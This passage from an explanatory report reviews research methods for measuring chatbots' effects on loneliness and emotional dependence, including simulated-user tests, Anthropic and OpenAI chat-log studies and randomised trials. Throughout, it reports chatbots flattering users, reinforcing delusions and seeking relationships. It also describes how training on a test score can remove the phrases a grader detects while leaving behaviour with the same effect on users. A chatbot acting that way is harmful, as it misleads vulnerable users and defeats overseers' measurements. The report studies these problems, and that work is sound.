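Neither study covers conversations about loneliness, so the direction of the error there is uncertain. An overly cooperative simulated user might accept a suggestion to call a friend when a lonely person would argue or change the subject, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. *CoMPASS* has the opposite fault because it instructs its simulated users to keep escalating even when the chatbot pushes back.

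Some researchers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. The simulated user in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) plans each message before writing it, reveals information gradually, and writes short messages with varying effort. *AI Psychosis* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's old Reddit posts. This gives them a real person's style and concerns, but a Reddit post is weak evidence of how its writer would respond to a chatbot.

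The chatbot in the test may be unrealistic too. Automated tests usually reach a model through its API, which lets programs send it messages directly, rather than through the app people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between the two in tests of whether chatbots reinforce delusions. Developers can reduce this problem by testing the whole product.

### From conduct to harm

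A simulated user, however realistic, becomes lonely, skips a dinner or comes back next week only if instructed to. *CoMPASS* instructs its simulated user to have a deep psychological need to escalate, so the user's growing attachment is part of the test's design, not an effect of the chatbot. The simulated user may also begin a message as if time had passed, even though nothing has happened to it since the last one.

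An evaluator could have the simulated user fill in a loneliness questionnaire at the end, but the answers would be a language model's prediction of what such a person might say. Unless studies have shown that these predictions match the answers of real people after months of use, they add little to the evaluator's own guess.

These tests also give every model the same number of conversations, with the same upper limit on their length, whereas real users choose how much to use a chatbot. Suppose one chatbot reinforces attachment in 2% of replies and another in 3%, but people find the first so pleasant that they use it twice as much. Users of the first will see four of these replies for every three that users of the second see, even though it scored better on the test.

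### Behaviour as a stand-in for harm

Researchers could first show in experiments with people that a model's behaviour causes harm, and developers could then test each new model for that behaviour in a few hours. The behaviour would stand in for the harm, as blood pressure does for heart attacks and strokes. Doctors treat high blood pressure before a patient has either, because trials have shown that lowering it prevents both.

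Sycophancy is one candidate, because it lowered people's satisfaction with their social interactions in the three-week experiment described earlier. Another is how strongly a model seeks a relationship, which researchers have also varied in a trial.

A behaviour measured in simulated conversations can stand in for a long-term outcome only if changing the behaviour changes the outcome and the model has no large effects on the outcome by other routes. Human-like language could easily fail this condition. A chatbot that talks about its feelings may also be more attentive, and people may keep coming back because of the attention. If so, a developer who removed the talk of feelings would improve the chatbot's score without making its users less dependent.

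In the simplest case, the change in the outcome is

change in outcome = b × change in behaviour + c,

where b is the effect of the behaviour on the outcome and c is the effect of everything else that changed in the model. A test of behaviour gives no information about c. Suppose earlier trials found that cutting relationship-building by ten percentage points lowers loneliness by 0.05 points on a questionnaire. A new model with 20 percentage points less of it should then lower loneliness by 0.10. But if the new model also has a better memory for personal details, and this raises loneliness by 0.15, its users will end up 0.05 points lonelier even though the test predicted an improvement.

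The link must also hold for new models, so b has to stay roughly the same. An effect measured with a text chatbot may be larger with a voice chatbot, or smaller once people are used to chatbots. Researchers can check this by running several trials with different models, measuring both the behaviour and the outcome in each, and seeing whether differences in one predict differences in the other. The experiment with 1,101 people provides only one such difference, between two versions of one model, and the outcome it measured was how human-like the model seemed.

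A stand-in measure can improve while the outcome it is meant to predict gets worse. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a large randomised trial around 1990, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. Similarly, a chatbot developer might reduce emotional reliance in tests by making replies colder, and some isolated people might then lose support that had been helping them.

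Developers can also train a chatbot on the stand-in measure itself, a problem that does not arise with blood pressure. Training may remove the phrases that a grader recognises but leave other behaviour that has the same effect on users. A model might stop declaring affection but end more of its replies with a personal question. Its score would improve, but the earlier trials would no longer be a good guide to what the score means. Developers would need to repeat the studies with people after major changes in training, and keep some of the test's conversations and grading rules out of training.

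## What millions of chat logs can show

Companies that run chatbots hold records of users' conversations. They can have a language model label a large sample of these, which shows how people use the product when nobody has given them a task or script. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a large study of this kind.

### Three kinds of distortion

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values.

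A chatbot can contribute to three kinds of distortion. In *reality distortion*, it leads the user towards a false belief, for example by agreeing that a neighbour is spying on them. In *value judgement distortion*, the user lets the chatbot make moral judgements for them, such as whether their husband is a bad person. In *action distortion*, the user lets the chatbot take over actions that ought to express their own values. For example, some users repeatedly had Claude write messages to someone they were dating and apparently sent them unchanged.

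It is rarely clear from a transcript what a user values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the *potential* for distortion, meaning that the conversation could lead to it. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and knows more than the patient. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but the patient isn't disempowered if the doctor does what the patient considers best. Distortion is *actualised* when the user adopts the false belief or acts against their own values. The researchers counted distortion as actualised only when the user's messages showed signs of it, as when people who had sent a message drafted by Claude came back and wrote "it wasn't me".

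They also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, attachment to Claude, reliance on it, and treating it as an authority. Reliance comes closest to emotional dependence. A moderate reliance rating means the user has difficulty functioning without the AI and is distressed when it is unavailable.

A small model first discarded about 93% of the conversations, such as purely technical ones, as irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on each scale as none, mild, moderate or severe.

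| Rating | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential for the other two distortions was rarer than for reality distortion, but still above 1 in 10,000. The researchers found no actualised value judgement distortion. They regard the actualised rates as lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

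The averages depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development, which made up roughly 40% of the total. A chatbot could therefore have a lower overall rate than Claude simply because a larger share of its users are programmers.

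At least 3,850 conversations, or about 0.26%, showed moderate or severe reliance. To find what these conversations had in common, the researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and has Claude describe each group without revealing individual chats. The descriptions suggest that about a quarter of these users lacked other support or had rejected it, and that reality distortion usually escalated within a conversation, as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it.

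These descriptions are weaker evidence than the ratings. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, tends to give the worst interpretation of a conversation. For example, it may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is.

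### Approval ratings and the rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

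The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. People also talked more about high-risk topics, though the rates rose within those topics too. Different people, or people with different complaints, may also have been giving ratings. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations a month, of which 300 have potential for distortion and 5,000 are complaints about plain errors. If a better model halves those complaints, users will rate only 7,500 conversations, and the share with potential for distortion will rise from 3% to 4% even though the number is still 300.

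Flagged conversations also received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This fits OpenAI's experience in April 2025, when users in a small live test seemed to like the flattering version of ChatGPT. Conversations with actualised reality distortion were also rated above average, which suggests that users often don't notice it. Those with actualised action distortion, where users often express regret, were rated below average.

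These ratings don't show that users preferred the distortion. People who ask for reassurance and get it may be easier to please than people with a bug to fix, although the researchers found the same pattern across topics, which counts against this explanation. More fundamentally, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so Anthropic's training signal was less biased than the raw ratings but didn't protect against such replies.

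### Heavy voice users of ChatGPT

Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Phang and colleagues could follow people from one conversation to the next in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, because they attached their labels to OpenAI's internal user identifiers. They studied Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They built a group of heavy users by adding, each day, the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages. Anyone added stayed in the group. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

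The researchers then ran 25 classifiers, each a language model prompted with a question about the conversation. Five check for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 check for specific signs, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable or the chatbot calling the user "honey", and run only if a related broad classifier gives a positive result. The classifiers produced about 36 million labels for over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. The researchers stored each user's labels but not the text of the conversations.

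In November 2024, a pop-up on ChatGPT's website invited people in both groups to answer 11 questions, including whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users, and stored them under the same identifiers. They could compare answers with labels for only about 400 people, partly because the classifiers covered only English. People who called ChatGPT a friend were more likely to have conversations flagged for affection and for seeking support. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves.

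Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. But most heavy users were not having emotional conversations. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth, ranked by how often they triggered the classifier, did so regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average for all heavy users would therefore describe both groups poorly. Heavy users' survey answers differed only slightly from those of the random sample.

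To measure change over three months, Phang and colleagues took each person with at least 14 days of use, calculated the share of their conversations that triggered a classifier each day, and fitted a straight line through the daily shares. The line was flat or falling for most people, but it rose for a small group.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. Some decline was likely afterwards, just as a patient who sees a doctor on their worst day will probably feel better the next week. The researchers also missed any attachment that had developed before that day. Where emotional use did rise, Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life, such as a breakup, was responsible.

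### When false alarms outnumber real cases

False alarms can distort these results too, just as they can inflate OpenAI's estimate of attached users. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
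| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 99.9% of conversations correctly, but more than half of its flags are false alarms. A researcher who just counts flags will report a rate of 0.19% when the true rate is 0.10%.

Someone who knew both error rates could correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.10%, which is correct. The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, though. If the researcher knew only that the false-alarm rate was between 0.05% and 0.15%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%.

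To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.1%, someone would have to check about 3,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms. Sharma and colleagues checked their main ratings, made by Claude Opus 4.5, against one person's labels for 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, though being within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. They also found that the cheaper model they used to screen conversations first discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

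The classifier flagged 0.076% of conversations for severe reality distortion, so its false alarms can't exceed 0.076% of all conversations. A false-alarm rate close to that limit could explain the entire figure, but the detailed patterns in the flagged conversations make this unlikely. It is much more plausible that the true rate is half the reported one, or that it is higher than reported because the classifier and the first model missed some cases.

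Classifier errors also affect comparisons between groups. Suppose harmful conversations are twice as common among heavy users, at 2,000 per million instead of 1,000. With the error rates in the example, the classifier will flag 2,798 conversations per million for heavy users and 1,899 for everyone else, which is only 1.47 times as many. Suppose instead that heavy users have no more harmful conversations than others, but their chats are longer and produce false alarms at twice the rate. The classifier will then flag 2,898 of their conversations per million, or 1.53 times as many. A researcher could easily mistake one situation for the other.

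Longer chats have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If a classifier checks each message and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag about 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100. Phang and colleagues had this problem in a trial they ran alongside the log study, because one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation.

They tried a correction that scores each conversation by the chance that a fixed-size random sample of its messages would include a flagged one. For a sample of 10, a conversation with one flag in 10 messages scores 1, and a conversation with one flag in 100 messages scores 0.1. After this correction, the heaviest users still triggered the classifiers more often, but by a smaller margin. The correction can also hide real differences in harm. If harm depends on the total number of bad replies, a long conversation with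 ten of them may be worse than a short one with one, even if the proportion is the same.

### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect classifier could rate only what is in the transcript. Suppose a user asks Claude how to word a message to her sister. One such request is unremarkable, but the fortieth that month may be a sign of dependence, and the two transcripts could be identical. Because Sharma and colleagues rated conversations in isolation, their figures also don't show how many people were affected. The roughly 1,140 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion could have come from 1,140 people or from a few hundred who kept returning to the same belief.

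Chat logs also leave out people who don't use the chatbot. Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of voice mode with other voice mode users, so they could not estimate how having ChatGPT affects a person compared with not having it. People who stop using a chatbot also disappear from the logs, whether they stopped because it was bad for them or because they no longer needed it.

Displacement is particularly hard to study from chat logs. Someone who stops mentioning friends may have lost touch with them, or may be seeing them so often that there is less to tell a chatbot.

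Finally, people choose how they use the product. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. But when Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text in their trial, they found no clear evidence that speaking aloud makes people more emotional. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

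### Adding surveys to the logs

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking users about their lives and linking the answers to their logs. The answers can measure outcomes that the logs can't, such as loneliness or time with friends, and researchers can use them to check the classifiers. The survey of ChatGPT users did this only in part, because users answered it once and most of the questions were about their opinions of ChatGPT.

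Repeated surveys are more useful than one-off surveys. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, collected chat logs from participants who agreed to share them and who repeatedly completed questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety, along with emoji ratings of their mood. The researchers used randomised identifiers to link the logs to the survey answers. Researchers can use data like these to compare people who were equally lonely at the start, and to see whether signs of attachment in the chats appear before or after loneliness increases.

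Even with surveys, people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse, and a study still needs non-users to measure the effect of using a chatbot at all. Confounding also remains a problem, because an event such as a breakup can increase chatbot use first and loneliness later.

### Who can study the logs

Privacy rules prevent some of the most useful analyses. Sharma and colleagues say privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Phang and colleagues did not link their labels to other information about users, and ChatGPT didn't collect some details they wanted to control for, such as gender. No one could read the flagged conversations to see which were false alarms. These restrictions protect people who may have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else, but they also make the results harder to check.

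Another problem is that the companies decide which questions anyone can ask. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of laboratories. It describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. They could publish unflattering results, but Anthropic had the final say over which data to share.

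The pilot gave outside researchers more independence but did not solve the measurement problems. They had to test their questions on a public collection of chats that contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Early results from the Oxford group link warmth in Claude's replies with positive feelings in its users. But Claude judged both from the same transcripts, and Anthropic notes that its original checks of the tool did not cover judgements of users' emotions. Each study also draws its own random sample, so outside researchers can't use the pilot's data to follow the same people over months.

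Other researchers ask users to donate their chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 145 usable transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, two companion chatbot services whose data outsiders can't otherwise obtain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Donated logs can contain a person's long history with a chatbot, and researchers can read them in full. But donors choose to take part, sometimes because something went wrong, so their logs can't show how common a harm is among all users.

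European law may soon give researchers another way to get data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. As Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, which can include risks to mental well-being. The obligations apply from January 2027. However, the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far it covers ordinary conversations, where most emotional use probably takes place.

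## A trial in which people chose their own dose

Chat logs record how people choose to use a chatbot, while a randomised trial leaves some of those choices to chance. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran such a trial alongside OpenAI's study of chat logs. They randomly assigned how participants talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to use it. The result that attracted the most attention was that heavier users ended up worse off, but the trial did not randomise time spent.

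### Nine groups and four questionnaires

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The nine resulting groups had about 109 people each and produced more than 300,000 messages in total.

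The trial measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. For loneliness, participants answered eight questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, on topics such as lacking companionship. Each answer was scored from 1 to 4. For socialising, they answered the six questions of the Lubben Social Network Scale, about how many relatives and friends they heard from at least once a month, could talk to about private matters and could call on for help.

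The Lubben scale can miss displacement because it counts the people someone is in touch with rather than the time they spend together. Someone who cancels half their dinners with friends but still hears from all of them every month will get the same score as before. The trial also lasted only four weeks, a short time for anyone to lose a friend.

### What chance decided

The trial assigned mode and type of conversation at random, so a difference in average loneliness between the text and voice groups would be good evidence that the mode caused it. But participants chose how much time to spend. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from about 1 minute to about 28. Those who spent more time were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the trial, and had more problematic use and less social contact, whatever mode or type of conversation they had.

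For this comparison, the trial is effectively a four-week cohort study. It is a fairly good one because the researchers recorded people's use directly and knew how lonely they were at the start. But confounding or reverse causation could explain the result, since someone with plans every evening has less time for a chatbot. MIT Media Lab's summary of the project lists duration of use among the factors for which the researchers can't establish causation.

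Fang and colleagues adjusted the final scores for starting scores, which removes much of the problem but probably not all of it. Suppose heavy users were 0.5 points lonelier than light users from the beginning and ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Suppose also that a fifth of the variation in starting scores within each group is random error, because people answer a little differently from day to day. Adjusting for starting scores then removes only four fifths of the gap, and the remaining 0.1 points look like an effect of heavy use. The adjustment also can't correct for later events, such as a breakup in the second week.

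### Two versions of the result

Fang and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper (March 2025) that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially for the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence.

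The researchers later revised the paper and added "Extended" before "Chatbot Use" in the title. The new abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. Its most prominent finding is that people who voluntarily used the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Both versions describe the same 981 people, so the apparent benefit of voice depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

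The main models in the March analysis adjusted for the time each person spent with ChatGPT. This adjustment is especially suspect because people decided how much time to spend after they knew which mode they had. Average use ranged from 4.35 minutes a day in one mode to 6.16 in another.

### Why adjusting for time spent can mislead

In a trial, researchers can safely adjust for something they measured before assignment, such as age, and this usually makes the estimate more precise. But if they adjust for something the assignment may have changed, they can hide a real effect or create a false one.

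Controlling for time spent can hide an effect, because time spent may be a mediator, as loneliness was in the second story about the invented teenagers. If a voice makes people lonelier only by making them talk for longer, comparing text and voice users who talk for the same time each day will show no difference.

It's less obvious how the same adjustment could create an effect. Suppose researchers assign 200 people to text and 200 to voice, half of each group is lonely, and neither mode changes anyone's loneliness. Lonely people use the chatbot more than the others do, and both lonely and non-lonely people use it more when assigned to voice.

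| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 70 | 130 |
| Lonely heavy users | 50 (71%) | 80 (62%) |
| Light users | 130 | 70 |
| Lonely light users | 50 (38%) | 20 (29%) |
| All lonely users | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

A researcher who adjusts for use will wrongly report that voice reduces loneliness, because voice users are less lonely than text users among both heavy and light users. The people who use text heavily are mainly lonely, whereas many people who aren't lonely also use voice heavily, which lowers average loneliness among heavy voice users. Few lonely people are left among the light users of voice, so average loneliness is lower in that group too. Random assignment had made the voice and text groups comparable, and adjusting for use undid this.

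In a simple linear model, the size of the distortion is easy to calculate:

adjusted difference = D − b × M,

where D is the difference in average loneliness between two modes, M is the difference in average minutes, and b is the rise in loneliness per extra minute among people with the same mode. In this trial, M was 1.81 minutes between the modes with the most and the least use. If b were 0.02 points and the two groups ended up equally lonely, the adjusted analysis would still credit the more heavily used mode with lowering loneliness by 0.036 points. Since heavier users did end up lonelier, b was positive, and the adjustment favoured whichever mode people used more. Letting the effect of voice vary with time spent, as Fang and colleagues also did, doesn't solve this.

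A researcher might reasonably want the adjusted figure to learn whether ten minutes of voice is better for people than ten minutes of text. But that requires measuring everything that affects both time spent and loneliness, as in a study without random assignment.

Two of the trial's starting scores had a similar problem. Participants first answered the questions about dependence and problematic use after a week with ChatGPT, presumably because the questions make little sense to someone who hasn't used it. If one mode had made people more dependent than another did during that week, and the difference had then stayed the same, adjusting for the first score would have removed most of the effect.

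### No group without AI

All 981 participants used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare voice with text but not using ChatGPT with not using it. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but ChatGPT may not have been the reason. People may have joined when they felt unusually lonely and recovered anyway, enjoyed taking part, or answered the questionnaire differently the second time they saw it. To measure how much of the drop was due to ChatGPT, the trial would have needed a group that went through the same four weeks without it.

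Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, and found no significant overall effect on social health over 21 days.

The result also depends on what the comparison group does instead. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, describes an experiment in which researchers assigned 296 students to two weeks of texting with another first-year student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or keeping a journal. Only texting with another student reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Sam looks harmless compared with a journal, but a person who talks to a chatbot instead of a fellow student may be worse off, even if the chatbot itself does them no harm.

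Neither null result rules out a small effect. The UBC experiment had about 99 students in each group. If the analysis used only the final scores, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between two groups. That is twice the difference in social satisfaction in the sycophancy experiment.

### A small dose for a short time

The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. The heaviest user spent only about 13 hours. Average use in one of the modes was below the five minutes a day that the researchers had asked for. People who worry about emotional dependence usually have in mind someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every evening, and the trial provides little evidence about such heavy use.

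The low dose also makes the lack of differences between modes less surprising. Each mode had about 327 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations from the final scores alone. Adjusting for starting scores makes smaller differences detectable, perhaps considerably smaller for loneliness, which changes slowly. Even so, the trial would probably have missed an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and nobody knows whether such an effect would have stayed that small after a year.

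The four scales did not cover whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or with an AI, and this preference may have changed. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked about it in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, which reports on a 28-day study with OpenAI. That study also had 981 participants and the same three types of conversation, and is apparently the same trial. Preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when conversations turned personal. A shift like this could come before any loss of contact with friends. If participants made the conversations personal themselves, though, the result is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the shift, because people who open up to a chatbot may already be losing interest in confiding in others.

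### Assigning the dose

The most direct way to learn the effects of heavier use is to assign it. Researchers could randomly assign people daily limits of 15, 30 or 60 minutes and compare them by the limit they received, whether or not they used all of it. They can also assign a dose of zero, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), where some participants gave up AI for two weeks.

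Limits make most sense for people who already use a chatbot a lot. A 30-minute limit changes nothing for someone who uses it for five minutes, and if researchers suspect that heavy use does harm, restricting it is easier to justify than asking people to use the chatbot more. However, people who reach the limit can open a different chatbot. If many do, the groups' total use will differ much less than their limits, and the trial will underestimate the effect of use. The trial would also need about 1,570 people for each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations from final scores alone.

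Alternatively, researchers can use an encouragement design, in which people choose how much to use the chatbot but a randomly selected group is encouraged to use it more, with reminders or a simple request. Comparing this group with the rest is a randomised comparison, even though the researchers don't control the dose.

### A request to talk to AI every day

*Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a large French trial designed to ask half of its participants to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with any generative AI tool they liked. The other half would carry on as usual, which for some people already included using AI. The main estimate, known as the intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone who received the request, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not. The researchers adjust this estimate only for things they measured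 before the request. They count days of conversation separately to see how far the request changed behaviour.

The plan allowed that conversations with an AI might help people make sense of their worries and then get on better with others, or might encourage them to dwell on those worries and take the place of human company. The results were consistently bad. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget and colleagues report that the request substantially raised social and emotional use of AI. People who received it became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the comparison group, and ate dinner alone more often. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), Osmonbekov reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that those who had the conversations rated them as pleasant.

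This is stronger evidence of harm than the link with heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial, because the request was assigned at random. But a trial this large can detect very small effects. Even the 8,000 people the French researchers had planned for to finish would have been enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being asked, averaged over people who complied and people who didn't. To estimate the effect of the extra use itself, a researcher can divide it by the change in use. Suppose a request leads 40% of people to spend ten more minutes a day with a chatbot and has no influence on the rest. If the whole group ends up 0.08 points lonelier than the comparison group, the effect on those who responded is

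0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20 points,

or 0.02 points per extra minute. Simply comparing people who complied with people who ignored the request would be a mistake, since it would bring back all the differences between people who choose to use a chatbot and people who don't.

The 0.20-point estimate applies only to people who used the chatbot more because they were asked to. People who would have talked to it for two hours a day anyway, and people who would never use it, don't contribute to the estimate. An encouragement design can therefore leave out the heavy users a regulator might care about most. The calculation also assumes that the request doesn't lead anyone to use the chatbot less.

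The estimate is also valid only if the request affects loneliness solely by changing use. This is doubtful in the French trial, because a daily instruction to discuss one's feelings and concerns may make people brood even before they open the chatbot. If the request in the example raised average loneliness by 0.04 points through brooding, the true effect of the extra use would be 0.10 points, half the estimate. A third group told to write about the same topics in a journal would help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of chatbot use. Errors in reported use can also bias the estimate. If people reported twice their actual extra use, the estimated effect per minute would be half the true one, though the intention-to-treat effect would not change.

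Trials that limit or encourage use can't show directly whether a dose has the same effect on people who want it as on people who don't. A design that Shi and colleagues used in two experiments could help. They asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had preferred the AI, but talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever their first preference. Researchers could study time in the same way by asking people how long they would like to spend with a chatbot each day, and then assigning them limits at random. They could then compare people who wanted an hour and got it with people who wanted an hour but got ten minutes.

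## A trial that varied how strongly the AI seeks a relationship

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants chose their own dose, which was the time they spent with the chatbot. Researchers can instead vary a property of the chatbot and assign that as the dose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned people to five versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Everyone then talked to their version on the same schedule.

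The chatbot at the relationship-seeking end of the range makes jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences it can't have had and gradually discloses more about itself. The chatbot at the other end is cold and formal.

### Making five doses of one behaviour

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal activity directly. Writing different instructions, such as "be fairly warm" and "be very warm", would have been simplest, but nobody knows whether "very" is twice as much as "fairly", and a user can sometimes talk a chatbot out of its instructions.

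A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activation = old activation + λ × v,

where v is the steering vector and λ is a number the researchers choose. Suppose an activation is (0.2, −0.5, 1.0) and the vector is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). With λ = 0.5 the activation becomes (0.4, −0.4, 0.7), and with λ = −0.5 it becomes (0.0, −0.6, 1.3). With λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

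The researchers learned the steering vector v from thousands of examples, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Training adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and relationship-avoiding replies less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model with downloadable weights, because steering requires access to the activations. They chose five doses of v: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

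Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the effects of steering vary from one sample to another and are unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues therefore checked that their doses worked as intended on a separate group of 297 people. Each person rated three prepared conversations and one live conversation at different values of λ, on scales such as cold to warm and robot-like to human-like. They also rated the chatbot's coherence.

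Between λ values of −1 and 1, ratings of relationship-seeking rose in a straight line, and coherence showed no significant trend. The researchers also tried −1.5 and 1.5 but left them out of the main studies after seeing signs that quality suffered at those values. The straight line matters because, if the step from 0.5 to 1 had barely changed how the chatbot came across, a bend in people's responses might only have reflected uneven steps in relationship-seeking.

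### Four weeks or one session

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, between April and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned three things: the dose (how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship), the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates) and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations. That made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. Because the three assignments were independent, comparisons between doses can include all participants, about 400 per dose.

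Most published comparisons are between the two positive doses and the two negative ones, with about 800 people on each side. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session, and the researchers found no evidence that dropout differed between the assigned groups. Uneven dropout could have made the groups less comparable, for example if people who disliked the warmest chatbot had left.

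Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomised the dose, topic and memory in this study too, but they did not randomise people between the two studies. A difference in results between four weeks of conversations and one session could therefore come from who joined each study, even though both groups came from the same pool. Neither study had a group that never used the chatbot.

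### The most appealing dose was a moderate one

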